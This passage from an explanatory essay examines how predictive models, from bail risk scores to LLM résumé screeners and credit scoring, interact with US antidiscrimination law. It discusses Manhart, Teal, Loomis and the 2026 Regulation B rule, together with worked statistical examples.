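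Sex can matter in the same way in criminal justice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in courts and note that treating women like men can overstate women's risk of reoffending. A model that uses sex could correct this. Women would gain from the greater accuracy, but the model would openly classify people by sex when making predictions.

### When the records themselves are biased

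All these results assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) argues that any prediction, whether by a person or a machine, projects past inequalities into the future. Arrest records are the standard example. Suppose 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of 1,000 white defendants commit a new crime, but the police catch 60% of the Black offenders and 40% of the white ones. There will be 120 rearrests of Black defendants and 80 of white defendants. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will therefore give Black defendants an average risk one and a half times that of white defendants, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

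Neither making the model more accurate nor giving it data on race can fix this. Testing it on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because the same police made the arrests in those records. The objection also applies to the simulations, because their predictions of no increase in crime are really predictions of no increase in arrests.

Health care costs are a similarly biased measure of illness, as Ziad Obermeyer and coauthors showed for the algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that the designers may have chosen cost for convenience, or that it may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers, who care about profit, while society cares about health. Telling the designers about a better measure may be enough if they chose cost for convenience, but they will probably need regulation if cost served their interests.

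Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that the bail study's main outcome doesn't depend on how the police behave, because a court knows whether a released defendant came to court. Biased judges still decide whose behavior anyone observes. But Rambachan and colleagues report a theoretical result that an algorithm trained on a judge's releases can be more favorable to a group the more that judge discriminates against it. This can happen when the judge has information the algorithm lacks and data exist only for the people the judge releases.

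But the reply does not work for predictions of rearrest, because the police distort the outcome itself. It also does not explain why people miss court. Many say they have no way to get there. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that Black residents of Boston tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents, so a correct prediction may partly reflect how far a person lives from court. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that whether to predict, and what to predict, are value judgments.

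A court could also use the same prediction to offer someone a ride instead of jailing them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a fictional city that spends \$10,000 on rides for people with court dates. Rides cost more for Black residents, who live farther away. A program that only maximized attendance would get 730 more people to court and give Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides would lower the increase in attendance by 20 people, to 710.

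### Language models scoring résumés

Many employers now use language models to screen applicants, and several studies have tested how these models respond to names. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 kinds of entry-level job. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and gave each résumé a name that suggested the applicant's race and sex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The table below shows how each group differed from white men with similar qualifications. The last column assumes that an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

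| Applicant | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

The effects barely changed when An and colleagues added a detailed job description or a statement about equal opportunity. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes the 2025 version of their study, which found that leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, favored women but disadvantaged Black men. The differences in hiring chances were about 1 to 3 percentage points. Companies have since replaced all of those models.

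Comparing applicants by race alone would have missed much of this, because Black women's higher scores nearly canceled out Black men's lower ones. Black applicants as a group scored only 0.07 points below white applicants. A company that audits race and sex separately could conclude that its model puts Black men at almost no disadvantage.

The higher scores for women are a gain for a disadvantaged group but not a disparate benefit, because they came from a preference rather than better prediction. The researchers assigned names at random, so the names carried no information about ability. An employer that relied on such scores could face a disparate treatment claim from a man who scored lower than a woman with an equivalent résumé, even though nobody told the model to consider sex.

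Other audits reached different results about who benefits. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that the models they tested slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They suspect this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases. But in Wilson and Caliskan's (2025) simulation, reported in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, some systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

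Whether a name raises or lowers an applicant's score can even depend on the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared identical résumés with and without names. One version of Claude scored a strong finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. So it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general help or harm Black applicants. An employer has to test the model it uses with its own instructions and job openings, and test again after each update.

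Human screeners may well be more biased than GPT-3.5. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The 1.4-point disadvantage for Black men under GPT-3.5 amounts to a hiring ratio of about 0.96. But the two studies were done about two decades apart and used different résumés, jobs and measures. A fair comparison would give the same applications to the model and to the recruiters it might replace.

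### Scores in the hands of judges

Simulations assume that everyone follows the model's recommendations, but judges do not always do so. Researchers have studied judges more than other decision-makers because later arrests and missed court dates give a fairly clear standard for checking predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

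Part of the reason is that courts use much simpler tools than the model in the New York simulation. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Six common bail tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which a coin toss would score 0.5. The measure is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to fail as riskier than a random person who doesn't.

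Judges also frequently override the scores, and they do so unevenly by race. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research on Kentucky, which introduced a bail risk tool as a reform. The tool did not increase releases overall. Racial disparities in release grew because judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges with a sentencing tool gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score.

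Geography could explain some of the statewide change in Kentucky. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes a finding that, before the reform, rural defendants in Kentucky were about 8 percentage points more likely to be jailed before trial than urban and suburban ones. If the scores led rural judges to release more people, and most rural defendants were white, the racial gap would grow even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The evidence that judges responded differently to similar defendants is more troubling because geography alone does not explain it.

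*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research finding that when judges override a bail tool, they more often favor white defendants and punish Black and Latino ones. Even a fair tool can therefore increase a disparity if judges trust its low-risk scores more for some defendants than for others.

One experiment suggests how this might happen. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a study in which judges read about fictional defendants, and some judges also saw an estimate of the chance of reoffending. For affluent defendants, seeing the estimate lowered the probability of a jail or prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4%. For relatively poor defendants, it raised the probability from 45.8% to 61.2%. Without the estimate, affluent defendants were about 14 percentage points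 more likely to be sentenced to jail or prison than poor ones, and with it they were about 17 points less likely. The judges may have sympathized with poor defendants until the estimate led them to see poverty as a sign of danger. However, they were responding to written cases, not sentencing real people.

Requiring judges to follow the scores might not solve the problem. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes how Virginia's judges changed their sentences when the tool was introduced and later relied on it less. The research it discusses estimates that strictly following the tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other defendants'. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones, so strictly following the tool could also have hurt Black defendants. Judges who overrode it because a defendant was young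 may have been showing mercy.

A model can still be beneficial when people use discretion in applying it. In *Better Together?*, social workers combined an algorithm's scores with what they knew about each family, and disadvantaged children appeared to gain more than others. It is unclear why this worked better than risk scores did in court, but the tool, the training or the kind of decision may explain the difference.

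There is much less evidence on employers and lenders. The *Mobley v. Workday* litigation might have provided some on hiring, but the plaintiffs' data contain no ages. The bail results do not transfer easily to companies, because a judge sees a defendant in person and can override a score, while a recruiter may never open the applications a model ranks last. A hiring model could therefore help or harm disadvantaged groups much more than a bail tool does.

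### What each kind of study can show

These studies answer different questions, and a court or regulator that receives one as evidence needs to know which.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past decisions with a model | What a group could gain if everyone followed the model | Whether people would follow it, and how those whom judges jailed or employers rejected would have done |
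| Changing names at random | Whether a name alone changes a score | Whether the score predicts performance, and who gets the job |
| Comparing results before and after scores arrive | What happened to disparities in practice | Whether the scores caused the change |
| Giving scores to randomly chosen decision-makers or cases | What the scores caused | Whether the result would hold elsewhere |

The last design is the most convincing test of a disparate benefit, but it needs many cases. Suppose judges jail 30% of defendants, and a city gives them scores in half of all cases, chosen at random. The city needs about 7,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 percentage points in the jailing rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting that the fall is 3 points larger for Black defendants than for white ones takes about 29,000 cases, even with equal numbers in each group. The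 comparison needs four times as many cases because each group's effect is estimated from only half of them, and the uncertainties in the two estimates add up.

New York's judges made about 150,000 bail decisions a year during the years the bail study covered, so the city could have run such a trial in a few months. A company with similar rates but 2,000 applicants a year would need more than 14 years, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

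## Whether a gain for a group can justify using a protected trait against an individual

Even if a large trial proved that a trait-aware model helps women, a man who lost a good client because of it could accept the results and still object that the firm used his sex against him, and that other people's gains do not make up for that. The Supreme Court heard similar disputes over pensions and promotions long before employers used hiring models, and it sided with the individual both times. A state court was later more receptive to accuracy as a justification in a case about a criminal risk score.

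### Accurate averages in a pension plan

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the pension dispute in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The Department employed about 10,000 men and 2,000 women, and paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average, the average woman's pension cost more. The Department therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay.

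Both sides agreed that women live longer on average, but the U.S. Supreme Court found disparate treatment because many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career and got nothing in return. Title VII protects individuals, so even a "true generalization about the class" did not justify the extra charge. The Department argued that men would otherwise subsidize women. The Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies, such as those from healthy workers to sick ones. The Court also noted that life expectancy differed by race, so the same logic would have let employers charge by race.

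The Department also argued that it had relied on longevity, not sex. The Court adopted a lower-court judge's reply: "Sex is exactly what it is based on." It also noted that Title VII contains no general defense based on cost. Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting on this point, thought it rational to use sex because employers can't know who will die early, and sex captures all the unknown reasons for the difference in longevity between men and women. Designers of predictive models include protected traits for much the same reason.

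*Manhart* applies quite directly to a hiring model that uses sex at prediction time. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex". In the sales example, the trait-aware model predicts 80 units for a man with a low rating and 100 for a woman with the same rating. The firm can't defend the difference by proving that both predictions are correct on average. It could point out that the Department used sex alone, whereas a model may use hundreds of inputs, but that probably won't help if changing only the person's sex changes the result.

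An employer may still be liable if it buys the model from a vendor. *Equality in Pension Plans* describes a 1983 case in which Arizona offered its employees annuities from an outside company it had selected. The company used separate mortality tables for men and women, so women received less per month. The Supreme Court held that this also violated Title VII.

But the Court in *Manhart* left room for using sex in a less personal way. An employer may still consider the makeup of its workforce when it estimates what a whole plan will cost. Suppose the Department's men and women earned the same on average, and count the men's old contribution as 1. A single rate that raised the same amount of money would be:

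$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 1 + 2{,}000 \times 1.1484}{12{,}000} \approx 1.025$$

Men would pay about 2.5% more than before, and women about 11% less. Yang and Dobbie's method for bail scores similarly uses race to estimate the right weights, then scores everyone with race set to the population average. *Manhart* is therefore a strong precedent against using a trait at prediction time, but a weak one against using it in training.

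*Manhart* does not forbid every use of sex in an individual decision. The Court allowed one nine years later in *Johnson*, where the agency relied on the absence of women from its skilled craft jobs, not on a claim that sex predicted who would be the better dispatcher. An employer that uses sex to correct a biased rating would need a similar justification, because greater accuracy is not enough.

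### A good final result for the group

The promotion case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut gave a written examination to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had done the job provisionally for almost two years, but they failed the examination and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed, using a process that the court of appeals described as affirmative action.

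| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the examination | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The examination fell well short of the four-fifths rule, but the state promoted Black candidates at a much higher rate than white candidates. It promoted 42% of the Black candidates who had passed and 17% of the white ones. The state argued that this final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defense.

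The Court disagreed, five to four. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of them would have passed instead of 26. Promoting some of the 26 did not help the other dozen or so, who never got to compete. Treating other Black employees well was therefore no defense, though Connecticut could still win by proving that the examination measured skills the job required.

Justice Lewis Powell, for the four dissenters, argued that plaintiffs who use group statistics to prove discrimination can't stop the employer from answering with statistics about the same group. In his view, the majority had to "ignore reality" to find an adverse impact on Black candidates when they were promoted at a higher rate. This objection is strong if disparate impact law is about how groups fare overall. The majority thought it was about removing unjustified barriers, which harm the people they stop even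 if the employer later favors others.

*Teal* clearly applies to a model that rejects people before a recruiter sees them. If the model disproportionately rejects Black applicants without a good enough reason, the employer can't make up for it by favoring Black applicants at the interview. The case applies less well to the inputs inside a model. An automatic rule that rejects everyone without a degree stops people as Connecticut's examination did. But an input that lowers an applicant's score by a few points, which other inputs can restore, doesn't stop anyone from competing. If the plaintiff can't separate the inputs, Title VII treats the whole model as one practice, so its overall results would count. However, an expert can often rerun a model without one input, and it is unclear whether that would make the input a separate practice.

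The decision also limits the idea that courts should weigh a disparate benefit when they judge a disparity. Connecticut lost even though it could show a larger advantage for Black candidates than most employers could. The state might do better under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 reading of Title VII, which treats unequal effects only as evidence of intent. Even the majority in *Teal* accepted that a racially balanced workforce can be relevant to whether an employer meant to discriminate.

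In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) reaches a conclusion close to the majority's on moral grounds. She imagines a test that wrongly marks many skilled men as unprepared. This helps unskilled men who never took the test, because they now face less competition. Hellman argues that this benefit matters morally but does not cure the unfairness to the men who were tested.

### Accuracy in a risk score

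Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that a judge should not consider a risk score that took his sex into account. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Both sides seemed to agree that men reoffend more often than women on average. The court reasoned that ignoring sex would make the tool misclassify both men and women, so including sex served accuracy and not a discriminatory purpose.

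This is close to the argument that failed in *Manhart*, but *Loomis* is a much weaker precedent than it first appears. As the court pointed out, Loomis claimed a violation of due process, not equal protection. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an equal protection case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Oklahoma had statistics on young men's drinking and driving, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups justify the law. The Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether a risk score fits individuals closely enough to pass that test.

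Loomis also failed to prove that the judge had relied on sex. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court added that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

The court also did not know how COMPAS used sex, because the company that made it kept the formula secret. Loomis believed the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the tool assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. These two methods would affect men in opposite ways. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers, which put the man in the riskiest 30% of men and the woman in the riskiest 10% of women. The man would get the higher score if the tool counted being male as a risk factor, but the woman would if it ranked each person within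 their own sex.

The court's point about misclassification supports the first method but not the second. Ranking people within their own group makes a woman look riskier than a man with the same record, even though women reoffend less. Congress banned this kind of adjustment for employment tests in 1991.

### Deciding what to believe and what to do

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* offers a possible way to separate the acceptable uses of a trait from the others. Hellman begins by distinguishing measures of fairness that concern what to believe about a person from those that concern what to do. Hellman invents a disease test, given to 100 people from each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

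| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, sick | 60 | 16 |
| Positive test, healthy | 20 | 5 |
| Negative test, sick | 6 | 22 |
| Negative test, healthy | 14 | 57 |

A positive result is correct for 75% of Greens and 76% of Blues, so a doctor should trust it about equally for both groups. But 59% of healthy Greens test positive, compared with 8% of healthy Blues. If a positive result sent people to jail instead of to a doctor, innocent Greens would be jailed much more often than innocent Blues. Hellman argues that the similar accuracy of positive results matters for what people should believe, but that fairness mostly concerns how they act on those results.

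Hellman makes a related distinction between two ways a model can use race. Labeling white defendants "high risk" at a score of six and Black defendants only at a score of eight would be disparate treatment. A model might instead use race to interpret other evidence. If unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, the model could count it only for white defendants. Hellman argues that this may not be disparate treatment under the Constitution.

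The argument relies on an analogy with eyewitnesses. When police look for a Black suspect because a witness described one, they rely on a generalization about witnesses, not about Black people. Similarly, a two-track model relies on a generalization about what housing reveals. Hellman also thinks race has only an indirect effect in such a model, much as census data does. The article covers race and constitutional law, not sex or Title VII. Hellman cautions that the Supreme Court has not ruled on these examples.

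The sales example suits this argument well. The managers gave every woman a low rating, so a woman's low rating means little. Because that is a fact about the managers, the firm could say that it uses sex only to interpret their ratings.

*Manhart* seems to rule out the simplest form of the distinction between belief and action. The Department could have said that it used sex only to form a belief about how long people would live, and then set everyone's contributions by the same rule, based on the expected cost of their pension. It would still have lost, because the belief determined what each woman paid.

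Hellman's narrower argument about interpreting evidence is somewhat stronger. The Department generalized about women, while the sales model partly generalizes about managers. But because the model does not use the women's ratings, it predicts the women's average of 100 for every woman, including one who would sell 70 and one who would sell 130. Sex also has an immediate effect, since changing that input alone can change who gets the client. A white defendant with unstable housing could make the same complaint about the model with two tracks.

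In employment, the distinction therefore probably holds only when individual scores don't use the trait. A firm may compare the sales of low-rated women and low-rated men to learn that its ratings are unreliable, and then fix them. It would take a serious legal risk by using each person's sex to score them. Hellman's argument is more likely to succeed in constitutional law, because *Manhart* interprets only Title VII, but judges who read *Craig* or *SFFA* broadly could reject it there too.

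### Who loses when there are only 100 places

The firm in the sales example has 100 men, 100 women and enough good clients for 100 people. The trait-blind model first picks the 50 men with high ratings. It can't tell the other 150 people apart, so it fills the remaining 50 places by lot:

- low-rated men: 50 × (50 ÷ 150) ≈ 17 places
- women: 100 × (50 ÷ 150) ≈ 33 places

The trait-aware model gives all 50 of those places to women. About 17 women gain a good client and about 17 men lose one. Each exchange adds 20 units to expected sales, so the firm gains about 333 units, or 3%.

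No one can say which 17 men lost out, because the lottery that would have picked them never took place. Each of the 50 low-rated men has lost a one-in-three chance. Each can also say that a woman with the same rating now has a 50% chance while he has none.

Some of these men would have been better choices than the women who replaced them. If the women vary as much as the men do, half of them sell like the high-rated men and half like the low-rated men. A low-rated man has an even chance of outselling a woman from the lower half, so he would outsell a randomly chosen woman at least a quarter of the time. The men who would have outsold their replacements are the individuals the Court had in mind in *Manhart*, for whom the generalization is wrong.

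The firm has other options, which distribute the losses differently. The last row of the table assumes that someone unbiased rates the women again and that the new ratings are as informative about women as the old ones are about men.

| Model | Chance for a high-rated man | Chance for a low-rated man | Chance for a woman | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-blind, biased ratings | 100% | 33% | 33% | 10,667 |
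| Trait-aware, biased ratings | 100% | 0% | 50% | 11,000 |
| Trait-blind, no ratings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Trait-blind, women rated again | 100% | 0% | 50% on average | 12,000 |

With fair ratings, the firm gives its clients to the 50 high-rated men and the 50 high-rated women, and sells more than under any other option. The low-rated men do exactly as badly as under the trait-aware model, but low-rated women now get no clients either, and no man could improve his chances by being a woman with the same rating. The legal objection to the trait-aware model is therefore that the 50 low-rated men lose to women about whom the firm knows nothing except their sex, rather than that they lose at all.

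This comparison weakens the firm's defense, because a court would ask why the firm relied on sex when it could have collected better information. The Supreme Court asked a similar question in *Orr v. Orr* (1979), excerpted in Oregon State University's *Equal Protection*, about an Alabama law that allowed courts to order husbands, but not wives, to pay alimony. The Court held that even if sex were a reliable sign of who needed support, Alabama had no reason to use it, because judges already held hearings on each couple's finances.

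New ratings cost money and may be impossible if the firm's records describe people who have left. If the firm instead dropped the ratings, about 25 high-rated men would lose good clients. They would have a weaker case than the low-rated men have under the trait-aware model, because the firm would be treating men and women alike. They could still argue that it dropped the ratings to change the balance between the sexes.

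### When one person's gain costs nobody else a place

A firm with 100 good clients can't give a client to another woman without taking that client from somebody else, but a judge can release a woman before trial without jailing a man to make room. In Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation, many more people could be released without more missed court dates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues make a similar point about diabetes screening, which the United States could offer every adult if doctors advised it.

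Someone can still lose, however. Risk tools that overstate women's risk of reoffending because they ignore sex also tend to understate men's, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note. A bail tool could have the same problem. Suppose that, among defendants with a certain record, 22% of men and 12% of women would miss court, and 80% of these defendants are men. A tool without data on sex gives everyone a risk of 20%:

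$$0.8 \times 22\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 20\%$$

If designers add sex as an input, the women's score falls to 12% and the men's rises to 22%. If the court releases people with a risk below 15%, the women now go free and the men are unaffected, since they would have been jailed anyway. If the cutoff is 21%, the old tool would have freed everyone, so adding sex sends the men to jail without helping the women.

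A court could avoid this by using sex only to lower scores. The men would keep their score of 20%, so none would be worse off than before. But if the cutoff is 15%, a man in jail could still say that a woman with his record would be free. Antidiscrimination law compares him with that woman, not with his own position under the old tool.

His complaint would be easier to remedy than a low-rated salesman's because the court could release him too, which also makes the unequal treatment harder to defend. In *Orr*, the Court observed that Alabama could help needy husbands along with needy wives at little extra cost. But releasing men with a 22% risk would mean more missed court dates, and a state could at least argue that the increase was too large.

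It also matters whether an accurate decision benefits the person being scored. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5. A model that ignores race estimates this patient's risk of diabetes at 1.9%, above the 1.5% threshold for screening, but only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. With race as an input, the model would advise against screening. Using Coots and colleagues' figures, a screening for this patient is worth:

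$$70 \times 0.013 - 1 = -0.09$$

If a screening costs \$100, the patient is about \$9 better off on average without it. So using race takes the screening away from this patient but still leaves them better off.

A man whose bail score rises from 20% to 22% gets no such benefit. The more accurate score may help the court and the public, but it can only hurt him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court overlooked this in *Loomis* when it wrote that accuracy benefits defendants, because the defendants who benefit are the women whose scores fall. In *Manhart*, too, the accurate charge kept male employees from paying more, at the expense of the women who paid it.

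Budgets limit how far many programs can expand. In the fictional city that pays for rides to court, money spent on one defendant's ride cannot be spent on another's. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to divide the rides between Black and white residents, only 19% chose the option that would get the most people to court. The poll suggests that many people would accept a somewhat less effective program for a distribution they consider fairer. A city that followed their wishes by allocating rides by race would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

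### Easier and harder combinations

The table ranks some typical uses from the legally easiest to the hardest.

| Use of the trait | Can the benefit expand? | Who loses | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None. A landlord waives a deposit for people whom a trait-blind model scores as safe | Yes | Nobody | Easiest |
| A firm compares groups to find biased ratings, then replaces the ratings for everyone | No | People who gained from the bias | Fairly safe, unless courts treat the firm's purpose as discrimination |
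| A doctor uses race to estimate a patient's risk | Yes | Few people, since the advice is for the patient's own benefit | Doubtful for public hospitals, which would be classifying patients by race |
| A court uses sex in a bail score | Yes | Men whose higher scores cross the cutoff | Doubtful, and *Loomis* did not decide the equal protection question |
| An employer uses sex to correct biased ratings at prediction time | No | Men with low ratings | Probably unlawful without a plan like the one in *Johnson* |
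| An employer uses a separate cutoff for each race | No | Applicants who would have passed a single cutoff | Hardest, because Congress banned such cutoffs for employment tests |

The order could change with the trait. A government that classifies people by sex must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective, which is a lower standard than strict scrutiny. Title VII makes no such distinction between sex and race, so a private employer gains little by using sex instead of race.

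An equal protection ruling on a tool that openly uses sex would help most with bail scores. The state would have to disclose how the tool uses sex, how much accuracy that adds, and how many men go to jail because of it. A court would also want to know whether better information about each defendant would make it unnecessary to consider sex.

For employers, the main open question is whether *Johnson* covers a trait-aware model that corrects the employer's own biased ratings. The agency in that case had no women in the jobs concerned, whereas half the salespeople in the example are women. If men have traditionally had nearly all the firm's lucrative clients, the firm might argue that this is the relevant imbalance. But the Supreme Court could narrow or overrule *Johnson* before it considers such a model. If the Court adopts the Office of Legal Counsel's view of racial balancing and applies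 it to sex, even a firm that had women rated again might have to defend its motive.

The firm could at least prove that the ratings mean different things for men and women. Suppose individual sales have a standard deviation of 30 units in each group. The difference between the average sales of the 100 women and the 50 low-rated men then has a standard error of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{100} + \frac{30^2}{50}} \approx 5.2$$

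The actual difference is 20 units, nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It would be harder to show that the managers had not also distorted the sales figures. The firm would also have to explain why someone else could not have rated the women before it assigned the clients.

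## Statutes and regulations that permit, limit or forbid helpful uses of protected traits

Title VII has no provision on predictive models, so a firm that wants to use sex to correct its managers' ratings has to rely on *Johnson*. Some other laws address such uses, but they differ in whether an organization may measure disparities, correct a model in light of them, or use protected traits to make decisions about individuals.

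### Credit scores that may favor older borrowers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Congress made an unusual exception for age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound credit scoring model, but may not count it against an elderly applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines elderly as 62 or older.

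Under the exception, a lender must score older applicants at least as high as the best-treated younger group, even when its records justify a lower score. Suppose a scoring model gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 49, and 30 points to those aged 50 to 61. If the lender's records justify 24 points for applicants aged 62 and over, it must still give them at least 30. If the records justified 35, the lender would have to give them 35.

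This openly uses a protected trait at prediction time, and it can only help the older group. A 25-year-old who is refused a loan for lack of the 20 points has no claim under the Act. The Act does not, however, let a lender give points for race or sex.

Regulation B makes it hard for lenders to measure racial disparities. It generally prohibits them from asking applicants about race or sex, except in mortgage lending and for a few other purposes, such as testing their own compliance. A car lender that wants to audit its model therefore often estimates race from surnames and addresses.

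### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA does allow lenders to use race or sex in one kind of program, the special purpose credit program. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the Act lets creditors set up these programs for an economically disadvantaged class of people or to meet special social needs.

Suppose a bank normally requires a credit score of 660 for small-business loans. It finds that Black business owners in its area rarely qualify, so it writes a plan to lend to them with scores as low as 620. The bank then lends to a Black owner with a score of 640 but refuses a white owner with the same score. Congress made such group-specific cutoffs possible in lending in the 1970s but banned them for employment tests in 1991.

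The justification also differs from the one for a trait-aware model. The bank has to show that the group lacks access to credit, but not that a score of 620 indicates a different credit risk for Black borrowers.

Governments, nonprofits and for-profit lenders can all offer these programs, but for-profit lenders must meet standards that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now sets.

### The 2026 Regulation B rule

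The CFPB published new standards on April 22, 2026, and they took effect on July 21. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* presents the changes as clarifications of what the Act requires. For special purpose programs they go much further than that, as the details in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) show:

| Question for a for-profit lender | Old rule | New rule |
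|---|---|---|
| May it limit a program by race, color, national origin or sex? | Yes | No |
| May it limit a program by age, religion or marital status? | Yes | Yes, with evidence about each participant |
| What must it show about the people it wants to help? | They probably would not get the credit, or would get it on worse terms | They would not get the credit |

Evidence must show that each participant would be refused credit because of the trait itself. A lender that proved this about its own decisions would come close to admitting disparate treatment. A program that only offers cheaper loans to people who could already borrow at a higher rate no longer qualifies.

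The CFPB did not restrict programs run by governments and nonprofits. But its reasoning covers programs that a for-profit company "participated in", so a bank can't easily avoid the restriction by working through a charity. In June the agency also withdrew its 2020 guidance on how to set up these programs (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026), calling it "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*).

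The rule's other major change was to remove the effects test, the name for disparate impact in credit law. Regulation B used to state that a neutral practice could violate ECOA because of its effects, but it now states that the Act contains no effects test. Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for car loans, credit cards and business loans.

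A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it is a proxy for a protected trait. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, the new official commentary covers proxies that a lender designs or applies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected traits. The word "advantaging" means the commentary could affect lenders that try to help a protected group. A bank that offers easier terms in certain postal codes because most residents are Black is using such a proxy. A lender that retrains its model from a new random starting point and keeps the version with the smaller racial gap probably isn't, because a random starting point doesn't stand in for anyone's race. It is harder to classify a lender that adds rent payments to its model partly to approve more Hispanic borrowers, since rent payments may well predict repayment for everyone.

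The CFPB was more permissive about advertising. The old rule let lenders encourage "traditionally disadvantaged groups" to apply, while the new rule lets them encourage any one group. The new rule's opponents point out that a sign encouraging white people to apply could discourage Black applicants.

### The lawsuits over Regulation B

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27. One plaintiff, SolasAI, sells software that helps companies find and reduce bias in their models. Lenders have less reason to buy it if ECOA doesn't cover unequal effects.

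The plaintiffs argue that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, the same phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs* to explain why Title VII covers unequal effects. The CFPB replies that ECOA lacks the effects-based language that courts have found in other statutes. The agency has a point, because the Supreme Court has relied mainly on a different phrase, "otherwise adversely affect," in later cases. The plaintiffs also cite ECOA's history, saying that Congress deleted draft language that would have suggested a limit to intentional discrimination and later twice rejected attempts to add such a limit.

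On special purpose programs, the plaintiffs say the CFPB may not decide that a policy Congress enacted is no longer needed. But Congress authorized for-profit programs only if they meet the agency's standards, so the agency has more discretion over them than over nonprofit programs. The court will have to decide whether the power to set standards includes the power to forbid any use of race or sex.

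Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts to hold that ECOA covers disparate impact if they reach the question, but expects the Supreme Court to be much less receptive. The plaintiffs also claim that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. If they won only on one of those grounds, the rule would go back to the agency without the court deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

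A later Consumer Finance Monitor post (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had not asked Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case continues. Lenders must follow the new rule unless the court sets it aside. The two sides are due to finish their written arguments on January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on October 29.

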